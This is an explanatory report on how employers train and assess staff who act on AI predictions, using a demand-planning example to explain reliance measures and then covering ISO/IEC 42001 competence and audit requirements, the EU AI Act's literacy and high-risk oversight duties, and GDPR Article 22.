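# Competence and training for staff who act on AI predictions

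## What it means to act on an AI prediction

Many employees now see an AI system's output before making routine decisions. A credit officer sees a risk score before approving a loan, and a buyer for a supermarket chain sees a forecast of next week's sales before placing an order. The person usually makes the final decision, and employers and lawmakers treat this as a safeguard because they assume the person will catch the model's mistakes. This works only if the person can tell a mistake from a sound output. Employers hope training will teach staff to do this.

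A prediction is any model output about something not yet known, whether a forecast, a risk score, a classification, or a recommendation built on one of these. A person overrides a prediction when they change or reject it.

Demand planning is a good example of how people act on predictions. A demand planner decides how much of each product a company should have in stock. Software forecasts each product's sales from past sales, prices and the season. The planner reviews the forecast and may change it, and the company orders stock based on the result. Goods go stale or tie up money if the final figure is too high, and shelves run empty if it is too low. Planners were overriding statistical forecasts for decades before the software was called AI, and researchers have been able to compare their changes with actual sales.

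### Prediction, recommendation, decision and outcome

Suppose a planner looks after a brand of iced tea. On Monday the model predicts sales of 1,000 cases for the following week. The warehouse holds 300 cases, and the company wants 100 left over as a buffer, so the ordering system recommends buying 800. The planner has heard that a large customer is bringing a promotion forward. Nobody has entered this change in the system, so the planner orders 1,100 instead. Customers buy 1,250 cases.

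The prediction was 1,000, the recommendation 800, the decision 1,100 and the outcome 1,250. People often treat these as one thing when they say "the AI got it wrong", but each can go wrong by itself. A good forecast leads to a bad recommendation if somebody has set the buffer at a month's supply for a product that spoils in a week. A planner can also accept the forecast but reject the recommended order quantity, because that quantity also depends on what a shortage costs compared with a surplus.

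Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make similar distinctions using statistical decision theory. Their framework consists of a state of the world that nobody knows yet (how much tea people will buy), a signal (the details of the case plus the AI's recommendation), an action, and a scoring rule that gives the action's payoff once the state is known.

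The outcome can mislead too. If the planner had ordered the recommended 800 cases, the warehouse would have held 1,100 and sold all of them. The forecast of 1,000 would then look decent against recorded sales of 1,100, because the company's records would not include the other 150 cases that customers wanted but could not get.

### Relying too much and relying too little

Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or changing the output when it is right, or at least better than the person's own estimate. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and rejecting or changing it when it is wrong.

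The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation, which they said false alarms commonly cause. Lee and See describe cases of both in *Trust in automation* (2004). The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

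Almost no sales forecast is exactly right, so how these terms apply to forecasts depends on whose estimate was closer. The planner's order of 1,100 cases implied expected sales of 1,300 (1,100 ordered plus 300 in the warehouse, less the buffer of 100). That estimate was off by 50 cases and the model's by 250, so the override helped.

But suppose the customer had cancelled the promotion on Thursday and sales had been 1,000. By the definition above, the planner under-relied on the model, although the decision was sensible on Monday. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the usual definition for this reason. They imagine two loan applications with identical details and an identical AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the recommendation counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, even though no one could have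 told the cases apart. They call this outcome-graded reliance and prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate whenever it can be expected to do better than the person.

Fok and Weld are right about single decisions, because a manager who judges a planner by one spectacular miss is mostly judging luck. Luck matters much less over several hundred decisions, and an employer can check only outcomes, so counting them is still worthwhile. Fok and Weld acknowledge that strategy-grading has a problem too. If people misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI, a sound strategy can still make the results worse.

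### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Asking planners whether they trust a model does not establish whether they rely on it. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is what the person does. In the psychological framework they borrow, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect whether a planner who trusts a model relies on it.

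People can act on advice from a source they don't trust, and they can reject advice from one they do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, mention a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that taking the advice is still the best option. Similarly, a planner who has 2,000 product forecasts to review before noon may accept nearly all of them despite having a low opinion of the model. A colleague who thinks highly of the model may still override its forecast for iced tea.

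Questionnaires can partly measure how much people rely on an AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported an experiment in which people's stated reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation.

A course that makes staff trust AI predictions more may not change how they act on them, and any change may be for the worse.

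### The two usual measures

Simply counting how often people agree with a model does not reveal much either, because they may have been going to give the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer twice, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. Two measures then cover the disagreements:

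- **Relative AI reliance** = cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched, divided by all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases in which the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm, divided by all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1. Not switching in the first group is under-reliance, and switching in the second is over-reliance.

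In an invented example, a planner judges, yes or no, whether each of 100 products will run out before the next delivery. The planner then sees the model's answer and may change their own. The planner and the model agree on 70 products, and are right on 62 of those. They disagree on the other 30.

In 20 of the 30 cases, the planner's first answer was wrong and the model's was right. The planner switched to the model's answer in 12 of these, so relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.60. In the other 10 cases, the planner's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. The planner kept the original answer in 7 of these, so relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.70.

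Neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance means much alone. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always keeps their own answer scores the reverse. Even both scores together are not enough to tell whether the human adds anything. The planner alone was right on 72 products (62 + 10) and the model alone on 82 (62 + 20). With the model's help, the planner was right on 81 (62 + 12 + 7), so the company would have done slightly better by letting the model answer everything. This result fails Schemmer and colleagues' performance test for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone.

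*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses the same two measures and a cruder one, the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. The planner's switch fraction is 15 out of 30, which counts the 12 good switches and the 3 bad ones together.

For numerical forecasts, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's, divided by the distance between the two estimates. A planner who first thinks 1,000, sees a forecast of 1,400 and settles on 1,100 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this measure works for numerical estimates, unlike the switch fraction. But it also measures only how far people moved, not whether they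 should have.

An employer can learn only a limited amount from these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 10 of which used relative AI reliance. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, and most of the tasks had a fixed correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a long exchange with a language model may have no clear moment when the person accepts or rejects anything. Both measures also require the person's first answer, which a planner never gives if the forecast is already there when they open the screen.

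### Competence, awareness and AI literacy

Employers will come across three terms for what their staff should have: competence, awareness and AI literacy. Competence is demonstrated ability to apply knowledge and skill to get an intended result. It is the subject of clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Awareness is less demanding and means that people know the organisation has an AI policy, how their work contributes to it and what happens if they ignore it. AI literacy is the EU AI Act's term for the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), Article 4 of the Act, as amended in 2026, requires employers to support the development of AI literacy but not to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

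The iced tea planner shows awareness by knowing that the company requires a written reason for each override. The planner shows literacy by explaining that the model learns from past sales and so can't account for a promotion that nobody entered. The planner shows competence by working through a batch of forecasts and changing only the ones that need it. Many people could give the explanation but fail the batch, and a certificate of attendance is not evidence that someone would pass it.

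### What training would have to change

Suppose 10 of the planner's 30 disagreements with the model concern products with promotions missing from the model's data, and the planner's first answer was right in 7 of those. The model was right in 17 of the other 20. Imagine two courses for planners. Course A encourages them to trust the model more. Course B teaches them to look for missing promotions, keep their own answer where they find one, and otherwise follow the model.

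| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Model followed, out of 30 | Right answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.70 | 15 | 81 |
| After course A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 21 | 83 |
| After course B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 20 | 86 |

Course A makes the planner no better at spotting the model's errors, though its organisers would probably report a success because accuracy rises. Before the course, the planner followed the model in 60% of the disagreements where it was right and 30% of those where it was wrong. Afterwards, the planner follows it in 80% and 50%. The gap is still 30 points, whereas after course B it is 55. Accuracy rose after course A only because the model is right in most of the disagreements, so almost any increase in how often the planner follows it helps. If the model were wrong in most of them, the same course would lower accuracy.

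*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates these effects with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people distinguish signal from noise. Discrimination ability is how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect, and response bias is their tendency to accept advice whatever its quality. Course A shifts response bias, and Course B improves discrimination ability.

Guo and colleagues make a similar separation in terms of payoff. They compare a person's actual score, B, with R, the best expected score that anyone could reach by choosing between the human's and the AI's answers with the same information. Between the two they place Rᵐ, the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did. R − Rᵐ is then the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from following it on the wrong cases. (They divide both by the gain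 that R offers over always using the better of the human and the AI, so that different studies can be compared.)

For the untrained planner, R is 86, the score expected from keeping the first answer on the ten promoted products and following the model on the rest. A planner who followed the model only 15 times could expect at most 82.5, and only if all 15 were products outside those ten. The untrained planner scored 81, so 3.5 of the 5 lost answers come from following the model too seldom and 1.5 from following it on the wrong products. This planner needs some of what course A offers, but course B offers that too.

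In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but the study found no evidence that participants had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

The question is therefore which training, if any, makes staff better at telling good outputs from bad ones. A study can show this only if it reports separately how often people followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong. Satisfaction scores, trust ratings and even a rise in accuracy are not enough.

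## The competence clause of ISO/IEC 42001

Employers looking for a standard to base their training on will probably come across ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Clause 7.2, on competence, is less than a page long and leaves each employer to decide what staff must be able to do.

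### What a management-system standard is

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs itself rather than the properties of a product. ISO (2023) defines a management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, along with the processes for achieving them. ISO 9001, the best-known standard of this type, covers quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks of its AI systems, chooses measures to reduce them and corrects what does not work.

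The standard doesn't specify how accurate a sales forecast has to be or how often planners should follow one. ISO is wary of putting such requirements into management-system standards. Under the heading "Exclusions", ISO (2021) asks anyone proposing a new one whether it would include product specifications, test methods or performance levels.

Clause 7.2 comes from a template that ISO committees share when they write management system standards. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023) sets out the template in draft, with advice for the writers. Every standard gets the same clause numbers, titles and core text, with the name of its own subject in place of "XXX". A company that already applies clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 will therefore recognise the duties in clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. The drawback is that the clause, which must also suit food safety and road traffic,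 contains nothing about how people misjudge predictions.

Organisations of any size can choose to adopt the standard, including those that only use AI systems made by others. According to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, certified organisations include the AI developer Anthropic, IBM (for its Granite models), the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. Of these, only the airport is mainly a user of AI. On 13 March 2026 CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the text of ISO (2023) unchanged as a European standard, which did not make it law. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, acknowledges that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

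### What clause 7.2 requires

Cyberday, a company that sells compliance software, describes four duties under clause 7.2. The organisation has to decide what competence each relevant role needs, make sure people have it, close any gaps and evaluate whether that worked, and keep records as evidence.

An organisation must decide what competence people need when their work affects its AI performance. ISO specifies in a note that performance includes "results achieved by using AI systems". A planner who turns a good forecast into a bad order therefore affects AI performance, even without working on the model. High Table's *ISO 27001 Clause 7.2 Competence* quotes the equivalent duty in information security, which covers anyone "doing work under its control", so agency staff and contractors count too.

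The organisation also has to work out its role. A retailer that buys forecasting software is a customer and user of AI. If it trains its own model, it is a developer as well, and needs to consider the people who build and test the model along with those who act on its output.

Either a vague or a precise description of competence could satisfy the wording of the clause. One company might require planners to "understand the forecasting tool", a requirement it is hard to imagine anyone failing. Another might require them to review 50 forecasts and identify those that omit a known promotion. The company may not even have to write its requirement down, since ISO advises standard writers that the verb "determine" does not by itself call for a document. In practice, though, a company with nothing in writing would struggle to show an auditor what it had decided.

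The clause requires organizations to make sure staff are competent through education, training or experience. A statistics degree, a course or ten years in a planning department might count. Competence means being able to get the intended result, so a degree is only evidence of competence, and is sometimes poor evidence.

*How to organize ISO 42001 training and awareness*, from Advisera, which sells such training, gives the example of hiring an internal auditor. The employer asks about the candidate's experience, checks their certificates and sends them on a course if they lack something. This makes sense for an auditor because auditing courses teach roughly what the job involves. An employer can learn much less from a planner's CV about whether they can tell a good forecast from a bad one.

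The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 27003:2017*, which summarises the same duty in information security, lists training, mentoring, moving people to other roles, hiring and contracting as ways to close a competence gap. It also advises organisations to check whether the measures they took worked.

ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Running the course on the planned date meets at most the first part of that definition. If the company ran the course so that planners would stop missing promotions, it also has to check whether they have stopped. Advisera's summary of clause 7.2 lists defining competence, checking whether staff have it and acquiring what is missing. It omits evaluating effectiveness, so an employer working only from that summary could easily omit it too.

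Records have to show that staff are competent. *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) advises companies to document how they verified competence. A marked exercise or a supervisor's notes from observing someone at work would be reasonable evidence, unlike an attendance list.

Clause 7.2 sets no minimum hours, syllabus, pass mark or date for a refresher. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, by Davies, describes the whole standard as "light on detail". This lack of detail is reasonable because hospitals and supermarkets need different things from their staff, and a rule of eight hours a year would be easy to meet without anyone learning much. But two certified companies may therefore mean quite different things by "competent".

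The clause sets no date for refresher training, which is a particular problem with AI. ISO notes in the standard's introduction that systems which keep learning change their behaviour during use. A planner who learned last year that the model overestimates demand after bank holidays may now be correcting an error the model no longer makes. The clause gives the employer no reason to test that planner again, unless the employer has decided that competence includes knowing how the current version behaves.

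### Awareness and the Annex A controls

Clause 7.3 requires only that staff be aware of the AI policy and what it means for their work. Advisera suggests raising awareness through videos, newsletter articles, short presentations and internal forums. These may well be enough for clause 7.3, but watching a video about the AI policy does not show that a planner is competent under clause 7.2. Employers who buy one course for both clauses can easily miss this difference.

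Annex A, a list of controls, contains several other provisions that affect people who use predictions. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. RiskProfs, a training company, counts 38 controls under nine objectives, numbered A.2 to A.10. ISMS.online, a compliance-software company, gives the titles of A.3.3 and A.4.6, and Davies describes what each group covers. The examples in the table's last column are invented.

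| Number | Subject | What it could mean for demand planners |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.3 | Reporting of concerns | Planners can report that the model keeps missing promotions, and someone has to respond |
| A.4.6 | Human resources | The company records what skills its AI systems require of the people who work with them |
| A.8 | Information for interested parties, including users | Planners receive documentation on what data the model uses and where it does badly |
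| A.9 | Use of AI systems, including responsible and intended use | Nobody uses a model built for weekly orders to decide which products to discontinue |

Training can't replace the information for users. A planner who doesn't know which promotions the model receives can't work out which ones are missing, however good the course was. Reporting concerns also matters, because an override corrects only one order. If planners override the same error every Monday and never report it, the error stays in the model and they have to keep correcting it.

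The Annex A controls are less binding than clause 7.2. An organisation that wants a certificate has to meet every clause, but it can leave out an Annex A control if it justifies this in a document called the statement of applicability. It can do so, for example, if it assessed its risks and found the control unnecessary. What these controls provide for planners may therefore depend on whether the organisation considered planners when it assessed its risks.

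The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, names three main concerns for organisations that use AI: over-reliance on its outputs, discriminatory results and suppliers who reveal too little. It doesn't list under-reliance, although a planner who keeps replacing good forecasts with worse ones also costs the company money. ISO's definition of risk covers any effect of uncertainty, positive or negative, so it is broad enough to include under-reliance.

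### Guidance from ISO and European standards bodies

ISO and IEC are also drafting ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. It covers human control and monitoring in all types of organisation (ISO, 2025). The project began in August 2023, according to DIN, the German standards body. The draft came out in November 2025 and was open for comment until 16 February 2026.

A European standard on the same subject is in draft. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) appeared on 30 July. According to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may be more useful to the company that sells the forecasting software than to the retailer training its planners.

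Employers who need help applying ISO/IEC 42001 can start with its Annex B, which has about 25 pages of guidance on the Annex A controls. The entry on human resources is the closest match for clause 7.2. NIST, the US standards institute, lists it as B.4.6 in a comparison with its own AI risk framework. Employers can also use ISO/IEC 27003, a separate implementation guide for information security, because the competence clause in that field is nearly identical.

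### How an auditor tests the clause

An organisation can follow the standard without a certificate. To get one, it pays a certification body to audit first its documents and readiness, then what it does in practice. Sajewski describes a three-year cycle, with surveillance audits after the first certification and recertification at the end. The organisation also has to run internal audits, using an outside firm or employees who don't run the management system.

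Auditors can't examine every employee, so they take samples. An auditor testing clause 7.2 would typically pick a few roles, ask what competence the company requires for each, and ask for the records of some of the people in them. It also helps to start with someone who uses an AI system's output and check whether the company has set competence requirements for that person's role. Companies are most likely to overlook roles such as buyer or planner, because people don't usually think of these jobs as AI work.

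Auditors can use interviews to check whether the records reflect actual competence. An auditor might ask a planner when the forecast tends to be wrong, what they did the last time they doubted it and whom they told. The auditor could then trace one override from the previous month to the person who made it, their training record, the gap the training was meant to close and the evidence that it did. BSI encourages internal auditors working with ISO 9001 to follow a trail like this wherever it leads.

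Auditors also find evidence about competence while examining other things, such as how staff handle an urgent order. IAF's *Revised ISO 9001 APG Paper on Auditing Competence* (2022) announced that an expert group on auditing had expanded its advice to cover competence throughout ISO 9001. IAF, the international forum for accreditation bodies, closed on 1 January 2026, and its website now refers visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. Accreditation bodies check certifiers, and Davies recommends using only a certifier registered with the national accreditation body.

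Since July 2025, a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has covered the bodies that certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, and much of it concerns independence (ISO, 2025). A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Its staff may teach generic public courses on AI management systems, but the exemption for teaching does not cover in-house training. A retailer therefore can't have the same firm design its planners' course and then certify its AI management system.

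ISO/IEC 42006 is much more specific about auditors than ISO/IEC 42001 is about staff. Each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work involving AI
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, within the past five years

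Every member of the audit team must also know the processes and risks of the client's industry, and the team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls. ISO sets hours for the auditors but not for the people they audit. The required knowledge includes risk assessment, data quality, bias and software development, but not how people over-rely or under-rely on a model's output. A fully qualified auditor may therefore not know what a good test of a planner's judgement looks like.

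### A finding that a planning team could receive

When an organisation fails to meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. The following is an invented illustration:

> Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to evaluate whether its actions to build competence were effective. In March the company gave its 14 demand planners a three-hour course on the new forecasting model, after an internal review found that they often did not notice when the model had no data on a promotion. The training file contains a signed attendance list and feedback forms with an average score of 4.6 out of 5, but the company has no evidence that planners now notice missing promotions. Two of the three planners the auditor interviewed did not know which promotions the model has data on.

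An auditor would probably call this a minor nonconformity if the company evaluated its other courses properly. It could become major if the company evaluated none of its training.

The company might respond by testing the 14 planners. That would supply the missing evaluations, but ISO defines corrective action as removing the cause of a problem so that it doesn't happen again. If the cause was a training form with no space for a test, the company should change the form too. The auditor can point out that an evaluation is missing but can't design one, since ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from recommending specific solutions.

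The auditor in this example did not write that the planners override too many forecasts, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on overrides. But the ISO draft guide on the shared template explains that a nonconformity can also be a failure to meet a requirement the organisation set for itself. If the company's own rules required planners to give a written reason for every override, and half of the overrides had none, the auditor could record that as a nonconformity.

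### Does certification only check paperwork?

One objection is that if auditors mostly read records, a certificate shows little about how well staff use predictions. A company could have perfect training records and planners who make poor decisions.

AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that a certificate applies to the management system, not to any individual's competence. It adds that a new company may be able to get certified before it is fully operational if its procedures, policies and governance are in place. Such a company may have made too few decisions for anyone to judge. *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* cites earlier research that found that problems with the audit process get too little attention.

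A certificate can also leave out the staff who act on AI predictions. AIQI Consortium notes that it may cover a single department, so a retailer could certify its data science team but not the planners who act on the team's forecasts. In its advice on the shared template, ISO warns that the description of what a management system covers should not mislead interested parties, but this helps only if customers read the description.

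Clause 7.2 requires more than paperwork. An organisation that trains people has to evaluate whether the training worked, and ISO tells its standard writers to use "effective" only for the ability to deliver intended results. BSI similarly says that judging effectiveness in an ISO 9001 internal audit means comparing a process's results with its objectives as well as checking that people followed it. On this reading, an auditor who accepts an attendance list as proof that a course worked is not applying the clause properly.

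That reading is correct, but the duty to evaluate applies only to actions an organisation takes to close gaps. If a company decides that all its planners are already competent because they have years of experience, it takes no action and has nothing to evaluate. An auditor could still argue that experience was not a good enough basis for the decision, but that would be much harder to prove than a missing test.

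The company also chooses the intended result of the training. It could decide that planners should be able to explain how the model works, give them a short quiz and, if they pass, truthfully report that the training was effective. Those planners could still handle a batch of forecasts badly.

Vague requirements are also safer for the company. Suppose it requires planners to find at least eight of ten missing promotions in a test. If a planner finds six and nobody does anything about it, an auditor can record a nonconformity. A competitor that asks only for "a good understanding of the forecasting tool" would probably pass, even if its planners would have found only four. A company that mainly wants the certificate therefore has a reason to ask less of its staff.

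Clause 9 partly makes up for this by requiring organisations to monitor and measure how their AI management system performs. ISO counts the results of using AI as part of performance, so an auditor could use the clause to ask whether planners' overrides make forecasts better or worse. But Davies notes that organisations are free to decide what they measure, and a company could count completed courses instead.

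The objection is therefore too strong as a criticism of the clause, which gives a serious employer a good reason to test staff properly, but it is mostly right about the certificate. A customer who wants to know whether a supplier's planners use forecasts well should ask what the supplier requires of them, how it tests them and how they did.

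## What laws and official guidance require

The EU AI Act sets a mild training duty for nearly every organisation that uses AI at work and stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The mild duty already applies. The stricter ones start in December 2027 at the earliest and will never cover most sales forecasts. Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary.

### The AI literacy duty before and after July 2026

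Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers providers, which are roughly the organisations that develop AI systems, and deployers, which use AI systems under their own authority. It has applied since 2 February 2025, but its wording changed on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both versions together.

Under the old wording, organisations had to make sure, "to their best extent", that their staff and anyone else using AI on their behalf had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Both versions require organisations to consider what people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

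The old version didn't require a guarantee either, since an employer who tried hard and failed had still acted "to their best extent". But it did set a vague target, which the new version removes. An authority could once have asked whether a planner who had watched a 20-minute video knew enough for the job, but it can now ask only whether the video was a reasonable way to help the planner learn. Clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 is more demanding because it requires organisations to evaluate whether their training worked.

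The European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave their reasons in recital 8 of the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation, and data indicated that it created extra compliance work, particularly for smaller firms. The legislators added that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires.

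These are good reasons to relax the duty for a five-person firm that uses a chatbot to write adverts, but the legislators also relaxed it for supermarket chains, where the reasons are weaker. Recital 8 contains no evidence on whether the old duty had improved anyone's knowledge, and national authorities had not yet begun to enforce that duty.

Enforcement of Article 4 of the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026, six days after the article's wording changed. Authorities can penalise breaches and are more likely to act if an incident results from a lack of training, according to updated answers from the European Commission, the EU's executive, quoted in *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026). Employers don't need a certificate and can keep their own record of training. Even before the amendment, the Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* stated that Article 4 did not oblige employers to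 measure their employees' knowledge.

The new Article 4 also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. The Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* already describes more than 40 courses, workshops and other initiatives, which date from before the amendment. In its *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy*, the Commission warns that copying an example does not create a presumption of compliance. It has neither endorsed nor evaluated the examples, so employers can use them to learn what other organisations do, but not whether it works.

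The AI Board, which represents the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives for AI literacy. Member states presented their work on AI literacy at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions no recommendations.

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the European think tank Interface, proposes that all staff learn what AI is and which systems the organisation uses. People who need AI for their jobs would also learn how their particular system fails and how to check its output. People who operate or oversee high-risk systems would have to pass a documented competence assessment, which the employer would review at least once a year or when the system changes.

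Demand planners would normally belong to the group that uses AI without overseeing a high-risk system. For this group, Interface asks employers to keep training records and a written explanation of why the training fits the role, but not to test anyone. This follows from the Act's ranking of AI systems by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, since a forecast that leaves iced tea to go stale in a warehouse doesn't threaten any of these.

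### What overseers of high-risk systems must have

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign the oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act leaves employers to work out what this means in each job.

For a credit officer who reviews a score before deciding on an application, competence might include noticing that the score counts a debt belonging to someone else with the same name. With enough authority, the officer can approve that application without a manager automatically reversing the decision. Support includes time to read the file and someone to ask about odd results. A better course won't give more time to an officer who has to clear 40 applications an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each.

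Article 14 applies to the provider, which has to design the system so that overseers can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely

The provider therefore supplies the tools and information for oversight, and the deployer supplies people who can use them. If the provider's manual does not list the kinds of applicant for whom the score is unreliable, the retailer will struggle to teach its officers about them.

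The item on automation bias is a modest requirement, because people can know about a bias and still have it. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite error, under-reliance, where an officer habitually rejects sound scores and may turn away customers who would repay. The items on understanding the system and interpreting its output cover this only indirectly.

Neither article applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the postponed dates for the high-risk rules. The rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery.

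The legislators postponed the rules partly because technical standards for providers were late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, didn't come out until October 2026. Member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. These are poor reasons to delay Article 26(2), since a retailer doesn't need a technical standard to give its credit officers more time.

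Some systems may remain exempt for longer. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempted private organisations using a high-risk system that was already on the market when the rules took effect, unless its design later changed significantly. A lender should therefore check when its system entered service as well as what it does.

### One retailer with three tools

Suppose a supermarket chain also offers a credit card. It uses a machine learning tool to forecast sales, another tool to assign warehouse tasks to workers based on their past speed and accuracy, and a third to score people who apply for the card.

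The demand forecast is not high-risk, because forecasting grocery sales is not among the uses listed in Annex III. The list covers specific uses in eight areas, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat it as exhaustive. Only Article 4 therefore applies to the planners who use the forecast. Even Article 4 may not apply if the forecast is very simple, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude some basic predictors, such as a simple estimate of how many items a shop will sell each day.

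The warehouse tool is high-risk because point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A tool that assigned each task to the next free worker would not be covered by this point, even if it used the same software.

The credit score is high-risk too. Point 5(b), which DLA Piper (2026) quotes, covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons (people rather than companies) or establishes their credit score. If the chain also supplied cafés, a model that assessed only those companies' accounts would fall outside point 5(b).

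The retailer can't avoid the high-risk rules by having an employee make the final decision. In the Commission's draft, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. Some listed systems that pose little risk are exempt. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* gives examples, such as systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. But no system is exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work or their finances. Both the warehouse tool and the credit score do this.

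| Tool | High-risk? | Duties that apply now | Main duties from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | No | Support AI literacy | No additional duties |
| Task allocation by past behaviour | Yes, point 4(b) | Support AI literacy; follow data-protection limits on automated decisions if the effect on workers is significant | Assign competent overseers with authority and support; inform workers and their representatives before use |
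| Consumer credit score | Yes, point 5(b) | Support AI literacy; follow data-protection limits on automated decisions | Assign competent overseers with authority and support; inform applicants; assess effects on fundamental rights before use |

Under the draft guidelines, several AI systems can count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. If a supplier sells the retailer a package that forecasts next week's sales and then uses the forecast to assign tasks to each worker, the whole package could be high-risk, but a separate forecast that planners use only to order stock would not be.

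Details of the classification could still change. The European Commission published the drafts on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. These may help employers more, because an employer that knows its credit-scoring system is high-risk still has to decide what a competent credit officer should be able to do.

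### When a human decision still counts as automated

The work of the retailer's credit officers is already subject to a legal test under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the organisation must then let that person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

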